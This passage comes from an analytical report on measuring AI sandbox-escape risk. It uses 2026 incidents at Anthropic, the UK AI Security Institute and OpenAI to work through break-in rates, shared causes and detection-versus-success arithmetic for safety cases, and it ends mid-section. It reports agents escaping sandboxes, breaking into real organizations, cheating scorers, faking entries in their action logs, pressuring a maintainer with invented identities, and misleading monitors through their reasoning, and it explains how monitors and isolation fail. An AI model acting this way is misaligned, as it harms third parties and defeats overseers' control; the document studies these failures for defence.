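More scenarios of the same kind would not settle the question. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows formally that a model can behave differently in tests without being certain that it is being tested, because its behaviour can depend on any regular difference between test prompts and real ones. If the model pursues different aims in the two settings, a finite test can't show what it would do in deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often voiced suspicion that it was being tested.

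A more promising approach is to change how strongly the model suspects a test and measure the effect on its behaviour. The same paper cites experiments by Hua and colleagues, who altered a model's internal activations so that it acted more as it does in deployment. Running Siren's scenarios with and without such a change would give two misuse rates, and the difference between them would show the direction of the bias and some of its size.

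## Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs: choosing the right denominator

Siren measures rates per opening, whereas a developer's ordinary test records usually give a rate over many runs, an unknown share of which had an opening. In July 2026, Anthropic published the figures needed to calculate such a rate, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of a total of three real organizations.

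### The incidents and their revision

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

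In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 made no progress on its assigned target, came across a real company with nearly the same name, and accessed several hundred rows of that company's data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the third exercise, an internal research model lost its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded the company was real.

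Anthropic stated that no model had deliberately tried to escape, since a misconfiguration had left the path open. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The six runs still count as escapes because an escape doesn't require intent.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised both the count and the explanation. The July search had missed a batch of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling records for METR, an independent AI evaluation organization. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a second configuration error prevented it. The model then broke into a third party's machine. The total is now seven runs in four incidents, all in exercises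 built by the same partner.

In July, Anthropic inferred from the models' written reasoning that they took the real systems for simulated ones. It now considers the models' written reasoning biased. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from its run one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly read the evidence that way at only about 1% of its actions. Adding signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention that it might be real, but no less likely to act. But a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

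The cause of the attacks affects how far the behaviour might carry over to deployment. If a false belief created by the prompt had caused them, they might be confined to tests with similar prompts. Recklessness in pursuing a task could appear elsewhere, although Anthropic thinks behaviour like this is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff. Two of its later publications on Anthropic address other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's August report. On 5 November, METR also published a study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as separate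 from the investigation. The counts below therefore depend on Anthropic's own searches.

### Rates per run and per incident

Six runs in 141,006 is a rate of about 1 in 23,500, and three incidents in 141,006 is about 1 in 47,000. The usual 95% confidence intervals are wide:

| What counts as an event | Events | Rate per run | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run with a break-in | 6 | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800 |
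| An incident | 3 | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,100 |

The interval in the first row assumes six independent events, but four of the six runs involved the same model, the same exercise and the same mistaken company. Counting incidents instead of runs removes that overlap, but the incidents still aren't fully independent, because one partner built all the exercises and the model in the January run found the same way out as the internal research model.

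Neither interval accounts for missed records, which turned out to be the larger problem. The fourth incident cannot simply be added to the numerator, because its transcript was not among the 141,006. Anthropic responded by searching about 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

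Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 69 million, roughly 2,900 times lower than the July rate, even though the number of known break-ins had gone up. The wider search included training environments, tests unrelated to hacking and logs of helper agents. Many of these probably gave the model no reason or way to attack anyone. Any developer can lower an incident rate by adding such records to the denominator.

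The second search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works. But a search that catches only 47% of comparable incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The people who designed this search also already knew about the four incidents, which gave it an advantage.

The count of six also leaves out any run that reached the internet without breaking into anything. Such runs would be escapes too, so the escape rate could be higher than the break-in rate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It reports that a review of Anthropic's internal evaluations found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to systems outside the sandbox being compromised.

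### How many runs had an open path?

The rate per run is the product of two quantities:

share of runs with an open path × chance of a break-in when the path is open.

For the 141,006 runs, only the product is known. The next table shows how much the second quantity depends on the number of runs in which the path was actually open.

| Runs with an open path | Share of all runs | Chance of a break-in on an open path |
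|---|---|---|
| 141,006 | 100% | 0.004% |
| 14,100 | 10% | 0.04% |
| 1,410 | 1% | 0.4% |
| 141 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 73 | 0.05% | 8% |

Anthropic later estimated the second quantity by simulating similar exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. These rates are probably too high to apply to the 141,006 evaluation runs, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, "severely harmful" included deceiving a person as well as breaking into a system, and models that said the environment was simulated were right. Even so, if the true chance was anywhere near these figures, only a small number of the 141,006 runs can have combined an open path with an exercise the model could not solve.

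A deployment's escape rate therefore depends on whether its sandboxes have an open path and how often agents misuse it, so Anthropic's rate of 1 in 23,500 may not apply. Over a million agent runs, that rate would give about 43 break-ins. The number would be zero if no sandbox had an open path, but 100,000 if they all had the same one and agents misused it in a tenth of runs. To choose between these estimates, a company would have to know the state of its own sandboxes, which Anthropic's records don't cover.

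Run length matters here, as it did in SandboxEscapeBench. Each of the seven runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work, and some involved about 2,000 actions, so even a correct rate per run would not apply to a customer-service session of a few minutes.

### One hole shared by many attempts

The misconfiguration was a shared cause, a single fault that affects many attempts at once. Suppose 1% of sandbox configurations have a hole, and a model that finds the hole always escapes. An attempt on a randomly chosen configuration then succeeds 1% of the time. With p = 1% and n = 1,000 attempts, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gives a 99.996% chance of at least one escape.

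If all 1,000 attempts face the same configuration, the right answer is 1%. Either the hole is there and every attempt succeeds, or it isn't and none does. The formula works if n is the number of separately built configurations instead of the number of attempts. With m configurations and a share h that have a hole, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (1 − h)^m.

| Separate configurations | Attempts on each | Chance of at least one escape | Expected number of escapes |
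|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6% | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 63% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.996% | 10 |

Every row has the same expected number of escapes, but the distribution differs. In the top row there is a 99% chance of no escapes and a 1% chance of a thousand. A reviewer who worries about the first escape would prefer that row, while one who worries about a thousand simultaneous escapes, which might overwhelm any response, may prefer the bottom row.

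The hole doesn't have to work every time. If each attempt on a flawed configuration succeeds with probability q, and there are a attempts on each configuration, the chance becomes

1 − [1 − h × (1 − (1 − q)^a)]^m.

If a configuration has a hole that works even 1% of the time, at least one of 1,000 attempts will almost certainly get through. The overall chance of an escape is still about 1%, because that is the chance that the configuration has such a hole. Once there are enough attempts to find any usable hole, more attempts hardly change the chance of a first escape, and most of the remaining risk depends on how well the configuration was built.

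Configurations also change. If a team rebuilds its sandbox every week, and each rebuild has an independent 1% chance of introducing a hole, the chance of introducing at least one hole in a year is 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41%. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify the network settings before every evaluation. They should also have the model under test look for a way out beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.

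Shared causes affect the value of a clean test in two ways. A thousand clean runs on one configuration reveal little about another that somebody builds separately. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size,

n / (1 + (a − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of runs, a is the number on each configuration and ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same configuration. If ρ is 1, a thousand runs on one configuration count as a single run. If it is 0.1, they count as about ten. By the earlier calculation for clean records, showing that fewer than 1% of configurations have a hole takes 299 clean configurations, however many runs each one gets.

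Testing the exact configuration that will be deployed, however, is very informative. If a hole would let 31% of attempts through, ten independent test attempts would all miss it only 2.4% of the time. This estimate applies to deployment only if the configuration stays the same and the test attempts are as determined as those in deployment.

A shared cause can also affect many decisions within one run. In July, Anthropic was encouraged that its internal research model had stopped when it recognized a real company. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, for up to ten actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every later stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic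 doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Layers of defence can also fail for the same reason. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. Suppose it adds a monitor that misses 10% of harmful runs, and the model's own restraint fails in 10% of runs. If the two failures are independent, both occur in 1% of runs. But Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of the actions in that incident, compared with about 50% when researchers removed the model's written reasoning. If the reasoning that leads a model to act also causes the monitor to miss the action, both layers can fail in close to 10% of runs.

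### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

At almost the same time, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a far higher rate. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

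Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of 4% to 15% if the runs are independent. That is about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate of 1 in 23,500. Safeguards probably don't explain the gap, because both organizations had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

The most obvious difference is internet access. AISI deliberately allowed it in all 122 runs so that agents could download tools, whereas an unknown and perhaps tiny share of Anthropic's 141,006 runs had it. If 8.2% of Anthropic's runs with internet access also led to a break-in, 73 such runs would be enough to produce the six cases. Internet access alone could therefore explain the whole gap, but the two sets of runs differed in other ways, so the calculation doesn't show that it does.

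One such difference is that AISI counted any unsanctioned live action, such as a public message offering to collaborate with other agents, while Anthropic counted only unauthorized access to an organization's systems. The most serious attempts in AISI's runs failed, so by Anthropic's criterion its count would be much lower, possibly zero. AISI's 8.2% measures how often agents misused access they had been given. None of the ten runs was an escape from the sandbox, since the internet was inside the permitted boundary and AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack its internal systems.

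The choice of models also raised the rate. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models had no cases in a combined 44 runs, which is consistent with a rate of up to 6.6%. A deployer who uses only one of these models has little reason to use the average of all seven.

AISI's challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. Several of Anthropic's incidents had a similar trigger, in that the target was out of reach or the model had run out of approaches to try. Most of the 141,006 runs may not have put the model in that situation. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the misbehavior in AISI's runs, because some agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

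The interval of 4% to 15% is also too narrow, because the ten cases were not independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. The agent left accounts and other materials online with instructions for reusing them, and agents in later runs found and used them.

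## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: attempts that help one another

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents shared their findings on a much larger scale than the agents in AISI's tests. In each ExploitGym task, an agent is given software with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a flag. OpenAI intended every agent to work alone in its own sandbox, but about 1,200 of them found a way to write to one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

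Most of what outsiders know comes from two documents of 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR report, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. The investigators couldn't query the model responsible for about 95% of the activity. They also had to leave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, and they expect some of its errors remain in their findings.

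### From a shared package service to Hugging Face

The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could all reach an internal service for installing software packages. In May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note on this service asking for it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same login. By 26 May, agents had relied partly on information from the notes to exploit a flaw in the service and reach the internet.

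A month later, agents took administrator control of the service. An alert on 27 June led staff to the activity, but they let the evaluation continue. The service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes. OpenAI also removed the shared login and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 7–8 | OpenAI launches tens of thousands of agents. Some reach the internet again and start new message boards on the package service. |
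| 9 | Two agents separately gain full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. |
| 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posts them. |
| 11 | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to disclose internal files. Hundreds of agents join in, and another agent runs its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. |
| 12 | The attack spreads to more of Hugging Face's systems. Many of the agents then stop at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. |
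| 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents. |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
| 20 | OpenAI connects the break-in with its own agents. |

The agents were trying to cheat on their tasks, many of which were impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Most didn't trust this shortcut, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the calculated flag would have been enough to pass.

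METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report still gives that explanation. The evidence is consistent with both. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%, though METR had no time to inspect these classifications in detail.

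Either way, a security reviewer would have had trouble predicting the attack from what Hugging Face had to offer, because much of the motive came from a false belief about a scorer that Hugging Face didn't run.

### How many attempts, and how many successes?

The number of attempts depends heavily on what counts as one attempt. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. METR counts about 700 attacking agents, and the attack as a whole can be counted as one incident.

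The denominator is just as uncertain. If OpenAI launched between 20,000 and 100,000 agents, between 0.7% and 3.5% of them joined the attack. The share was 58% among the 1,200 that used the message board, and over 90% among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

The usual 95% interval for 700 out of 1,200 is 56% to 61%, but it has little meaning here because it assumes the agents acted independently. On METR's timeline, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed it could read Hugging Face's files. If that agent had failed, the final count might have been far lower.

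### What sharing does to the arithmetic

Suppose 1,200 agents each make one attempt, one after another, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%, and the expected number of successes is 1.2.

Now let the first agent to succeed post its method, so that every later agent succeeds with probability q instead of p. With N agents, the chance of a first success is still P = 1 − (1 − p)^N, because nothing changes until someone succeeds. The average number of attempts up to the first success, or to the end if there is none, is P/p. The expected number of successes is therefore

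P + q × (N − P/p).

In the example, P/p is about 699, which leaves an average of 501 attempts after the discovery. The table shows how the expected number of successes depends on how useful the posted method is.

| Success rate after the first success | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no sharing) | 70% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 70% | 5.7 |
| 10% | 70% | 51 |
| 50% | 70% | 251 |

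Sharing a complete escape therefore makes the damage larger without making a first escape more likely. But when an escape takes several steps and agents can share each one, sharing also makes a first escape more likely. If an escape takes two steps and an agent has a 0.1% chance at each, an agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of completing both. The chance that any of 1,200 isolated agents does so is 0.12%. If the agents share, one success at the first step lets all 1,200 try the second. The chance that at least one agent succeeds is about 70% at each step, so the chance of an escape is 70% × 70%, or 49%, about 400 times as high as without sharing. With three steps, sharing raises the chance from about one in 830,000 to 34%.

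The message board let agents continue from progress that other agents had saved. One agent that had little budget left gave its notes to another that had the same task and much more budget. The second agent went on to direct hundreds of others.

A discovery may also spread faster when an agent shares it as reusable code. METR reports that at least three agents seem to have found a way to fake entries in the record of their own actions without others taking it up. Then one agent posted reusable code for it. By the end of that day, at least 30 agents had faked entries, and the total eventually reached at least 96. The code is a plausible reason for the spread, but METR isn't sure why the earlier discoveries didn't spread, and some of its reconstructed times may be wrong.

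Agents also shared their failures. One tried to force its sandbox to restart and never came back. Within ten minutes, others had posted warnings not to repeat the test. The group became more cautious after losing one run, while isolated agents could have lost many to the same mistake.

### What tests of single agents miss

A tester who runs 1,200 isolated agents on the two-step escape above has a 99.9% chance of seeing no escapes. After seeing none, the tester could use the rule of three to report, correctly and with 95% confidence, that the escape rate is below 0.25% per agent. But if the 1,200 agents shared what they learned, they would have a 49% chance of escaping as a group.

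Staged tests like Google DeepMind's come closer, because they give a success rate for every step. For agents that share, the tester must first work out the chance that anyone in the group passes each step, and only then multiply:

[1 − (1 − p₁)^N] × [1 − (1 − p₂)^N] × …

This still assumes that agents only add more tries, but in July they also helped one another. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it can never see how the scorer handles the submission. On the board, agents nearly out of budget set up scripts to send the others information about the scorer after their own runs had ended. One of these scripts revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. A lone agent couldn't have used this result, however many times it tried.

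The presence of other agents can also raise or lower propensity. Many agents recognized that the attack was out of scope, and one justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". METR found one agent that refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the group. Of the 100 agents whose reasons METR had classified, only 21 mentioned helping others and 25 had received an assignment, so most may have joined because the attack suddenly looked useful for their own tasks. In Siren, by contrast, models left the sandbox less often when they had a tool for reporting flaws and could see other models' reports.

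A tester could measure part of this by planting a working method where a group of agents will find it and counting how many use it. That gives an estimate of q, the success rate after a discovery. Measuring the chance that a group makes the discovery takes many more agents, because each group counts as only one independent trial. Ruling out a 1% chance of escape per group takes 299 groups without an escape, or 358,800 agents in groups of 1,200, and testing the same number of agents in isolation would not be a substitute.

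### What isolation between agents buys

Splitting the agents into smaller groups that can't communicate with each other limits how many agents can use a discovery. The table shows the same 1,200 agents divided in different ways. Each step has a 0.1% success rate, and in the third column the rate rises to 50% within a group after that group's first success.

| Agents per group | Number of groups | Expected successes, one-step escape | Chance of any two-step escape |
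|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 251 | 49% |
| 100 | 12 | 30 | 10% |
| 10 | 120 | 3.9 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 1,200 | 1.2 | 0.12% |

For small groups, the chance of an escape that takes k steps is approximately

N × g^(k−1) × p^k,

where g is the number of agents per group. Halving the group size halves the risk of a two-step escape and cuts the risk of a three-step escape to a quarter. It does nothing for a one-step escape, which has a 70% chance of happening at least once however the agents are divided.

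Isolation has to cover every service the agents share, including those nobody thinks of as a way to communicate. OpenAI's agents improvised several channels. The main message board in July wasn't the first that week, and the agent that started it did so independently of the earlier one. Agents running the same model tend to come up with the same approaches, so a designer should expect them to find an available channel without agreeing on it beforehand.

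Earlier attempts can also help later ones. On 19 July, a different internal model in a separate evaluation found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. Erasing such material helps, but it can't undo what a model has learned in training. The old notes disappeared when OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July, but the agents that built the new board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorized communication had risen sharply during that model's training, and concluded that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels.

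### Was the sandbox to blame?

One could object that the number of agents matters little, because a properly built sandbox would have held all of them. Considerable evidence supports this. Agents from different runs shared a service and, until July, a login. OpenAI restarted the evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken over that service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened (Fortune, 2026). The agents also ran without the safeguards of released products. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could lower the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

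Some of the discoveries didn't depend on sharing between agents. The second agent to take control of its virtual machine on 9 July did so independently of the first, then got past the network controls and reached the internet. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the Hugging Face break-in to an instance of its internal model, although METR credits the first file disclosure and the first running of commands to different agents. A few very capable agents might have got far without the other 700.

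But not every weakness was a careless setting. OpenAI had closed the route that agents used in June, and in July they got out through a previously unknown flaw. Tens of thousands of agents searching for days are likely to find even an obscure flaw. The internet access in May depended partly on shared information, and most of the 700 attackers joined after others had shown that the attack worked. METR judges that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the milestones the agents reached together. Most of those milestones concerned the scorer rather than Hugging Face, and METR concedes that measuring their difficulty would take further experiments.

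The sandbox was also supposed to isolate the agents from one another, though the objection treats that isolation as separate from the sandbox. In the two-step example, full isolation lowers the chance of an escape from 49% to 0.12%. If the agents could still share information, a developer would have to reduce the success rate at each step about 34-fold to get the same result. A 100-fold reduction would lower the chance of an escape further, to 0.014%, but only if it held for every step and for agents that had read one another's messages.

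Nobody has published a rerun of the evaluation with the same weaknesses but no way to communicate, which would show how much each factor contributed. OpenAI has since removed the package service from this research environment. This closed both an escape route and a communication channel, so if escapes later fall, it will be unclear which mattered more.

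## Safety cases: does an attempt succeed before one is caught?

OpenAI removed the package service after finding out how its agents had used it. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n does not account for such a response. A developer that expects a huge number of attempts can instead argue that it will catch a failed attempt and act on it before any attempt succeeds.

An argument like this belongs in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the format comes from older safety-critical industries. Clymer and colleagues count six British industries that use it.

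Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. A developer can claim that the system cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, that control measures would prevent one, that the system behaves well although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. A containment design mainly supports the claim about control measures. To make it, the developer assumes that the model uses its best available strategy for causing harm, and shows that the measures would still stop it.

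### The race between success and detection

Clymer and colleagues divide a large deployment into subsystems, such as one copy of a model together with the watchdog models that check its output. They call it naive to apply the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n to these subsystems, partly because developers may see failed attempts and react. A developer who sees one copy make a competent attempt to exfiltrate its weights would probably watch all similar copies more closely or shut them down.

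Their example of a response is deliberately extreme. As soon as the developer catches one clear and competent attempt, it withdraws all its AI systems until reviewers approve the safety case again. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches any attempt, so the risk is

P(at least one competent attempt) × P(success before the first catch, given an attempt).

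To calculate the second probability, suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the developer catches it in time with probability c. Otherwise it fails unnoticed, and the next attempt starts under the same conditions. The first attempt succeeds with probability s. The first fails unnoticed and the second succeeds with probability (1 − s − c)s, and so on. Adding up all the possibilities gives

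s + (1 − s − c)s + (1 − s − c)²s + … = s / (s + c).

Unnoticed failures settle nothing, so the answer depends only on how successes compare with catches. The table uses s = 0.1%.

| Chance of catching each attempt | Chance that a success comes first | Average number of attempts before a success or a catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 500 |
| 1% | 9% | 91 |
| 10% | 1% | 10 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2 |

Without detection, the probability that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds would be above 99.9%. With a monitor that catches one attempt in ten, the probability that an attempt succeeds before one is caught would be 1%.

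The formula s/(s + c) does not include the number of attempts. Ten million attempts carry the same 1% risk as ten thousand, because the developer will usually have stopped everything after about ten. A developer who can't estimate how many opportunities its agents will meet can therefore still set an upper limit on the risk. That limit can't be lower than s, however good the monitor is, because the first attempt may succeed.

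Detection also makes the risk much easier to test. The fraction s/(s + c) is the share of successes among attempts that end in either a success or a catch, so the earlier calculation for clean records applies to catches. If test attempts produce 299 catches and no success, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a success coming first is below 1%. When the monitor catches 10% of attempts, getting 299 catches takes about 3,000 runs. Without detection, it would take about three million runs to show with the same confidence that the chance of any success in 10,000 attempts is below 1%. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring both rates in mock environments, where the model uses the best strategies testers can find.

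The risk also depends on how likely the agent is to make a competent attempt at all. If there is a 1% chance that an attempt succeeds before one is caught, a developer can meet the example limit of 0.1% for a whole deployment only if the chance of at least one competent attempt is at most 10%. That is hard to show for an agent with very many opportunities. In Siren, recent Claude models reached outside their sandboxes in 21–32% of scenarios, although few of those actions would count as competent attempts at a catastrophe.

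### When the rates change or the monitor is blind

The formula uses the same chance of success for every attempt. Clymer and colleagues point out that this is wrong, because a model whose attempt fails unnoticed may learn something about the control measures. If its chance of success starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after each unnoticed failure, while the developer still catches 10% of attempts, the chance that a success comes first is about 8%, compared with 1% without learning. They suggest giving the model a conservative number of failed practice attempts before measuring its success rate. For agents that share information, as OpenAI's did in July, the practice would have to cover what the whole group could learn.

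A larger problem is a method of attack that the monitor can't recognize. Say a developer is 95% sure that its monitor catches a tenth of attempts, but there is a 5% chance that it catches none of the attempts this model would make. In the bad case, 10,000 attempts almost certainly include a success, so the overall risk is

95% × 1% + 5% × 100% ≈ 6%.

Most of this risk comes from doubt about the monitor, and catching more attempts of a familiar kind would do little to remove that doubt. Detection can also fall sharply, as it did when Mythos 5's written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of actions when it saw the reasoning and 50% when it didn't. If those were the chances of catching an attempt, and s were 0.1%, the risk would be 9% with the reasoning and 0.2% without it.

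A developer may not know that its monitoring has stopped working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on a personal blog, reports that Anthropic disclosed a gap in a classifier for its chemical and biological safeguards, which the company took eleven months to notice. An escape monitor could fail in the same way.

Three US agencies addressed this problem in voluntary practices published on 16 October 2026. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want developers to have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, and to check monitors and shutdown mechanisms before restarting agents. They also recommend canaries, which are decoys planted in an environment to reveal an agent that has gained access outside its bounds. A canary can raise c even if the developer doesn't recognize the method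 the agent used.

### Attempts already under way

Catching an attempt doesn't instantly stop the others. Suppose 1,000 attempts are under way when the developer catches the first one, and all of them finish before the shutdown takes effect. At s = 0.1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, the same as for 1,000 attempts with no monitor.

In general, if m attempts finish between the first catch and the shutdown, the total risk is

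s/(s + c) + c/(s + c) × [1 − (1 − s)^m].

| Attempts that finish after the first catch | Total risk with s = 0.1% and c = 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 64% |

While the risk is small, the wait for the first catch contributes about s/c to it, and the delay between that catch and the shutdown contributes about s × m. The two are equal when m = 1/c. If a monitor catches 10% of attempts, the delay contributes more once more than ten attempts can finish before the shutdown. A faster shutdown then reduces the risk more than a monitor that catches more attempts.

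The size of the deployment matters again, because m is the number of attempts per hour multiplied by the delay in hours. With ten times as many agents, ten times as many attempts finish before the shutdown.

Clymer and colleagues worry about AI systems deliberately attacking at the same time, so that at least one succeeds before the developer can respond. To coordinate, the systems must know when to begin, so a developer could monitor their communication and estimate the chance that many illicit messages go unnoticed. Attempts can also coincide without a plan, as many did in the Hugging Face attack.

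### How long responses took in 2026

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI set itself response targets in August 2026. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the affected activity. The two targets add up to about an hour. The monitoring system examines the model's internal activity at every token it produces and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. It adds an estimated 20% to the compute used by the activity being monitored.

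An incident on 20 September tested the new system when a model in training got around network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, the alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, well inside the targets. The automatic kill switch then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

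Earlier incidents took much longer to discover. OpenAI took nine days to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and its early catch in June had stopped nothing because staff let the evaluation continue. Anthropic did not discover a January break-in until August. It says it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs had ended. If a developer reviews a tenth of its transcripts after the runs end and its monitor detects 80% of the attempts in them, c is only 8%, and every catch comes too late to stop the run.

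The next table gives the chance of at least one success during a delay of each of these lengths, in a deployment where agents make 10 or 100 attempts per hour and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success.

| Delay | Example | 10 attempts per hour | 100 attempts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | OpenAI's August targets | 1% | 10% |
| 2 hours 45 minutes | OpenAI's run of 20 September | 3% | 24% |
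| 9 days | Hugging Face attack | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 7 months | Anthropic's January incident | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Both attempt rates are invented, and the delay on 20 September involved a single run, so the table can't be used to judge how dangerous the actual incidents were. But it shows that s/(s + c) is useful only if the developer responds within hours, or even faster in a busy deployment.

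Some published delays measure how long it took to tell the victim about a breach, which can be longer than it took to detect the breach. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia, which pays health and social benefits, that OpenAI's agents had breached one of the agency's portals. The agency could not respond on its own during that time, but OpenAI may have known about the breach for part of it.

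A monitor that blocks an agent's action before it runs removes the delay in stopping that agent. Anthropic has built a classifier for its evaluations that blocks an escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Other agents can continue until someone decides to stop them too.

### What happens after a catch

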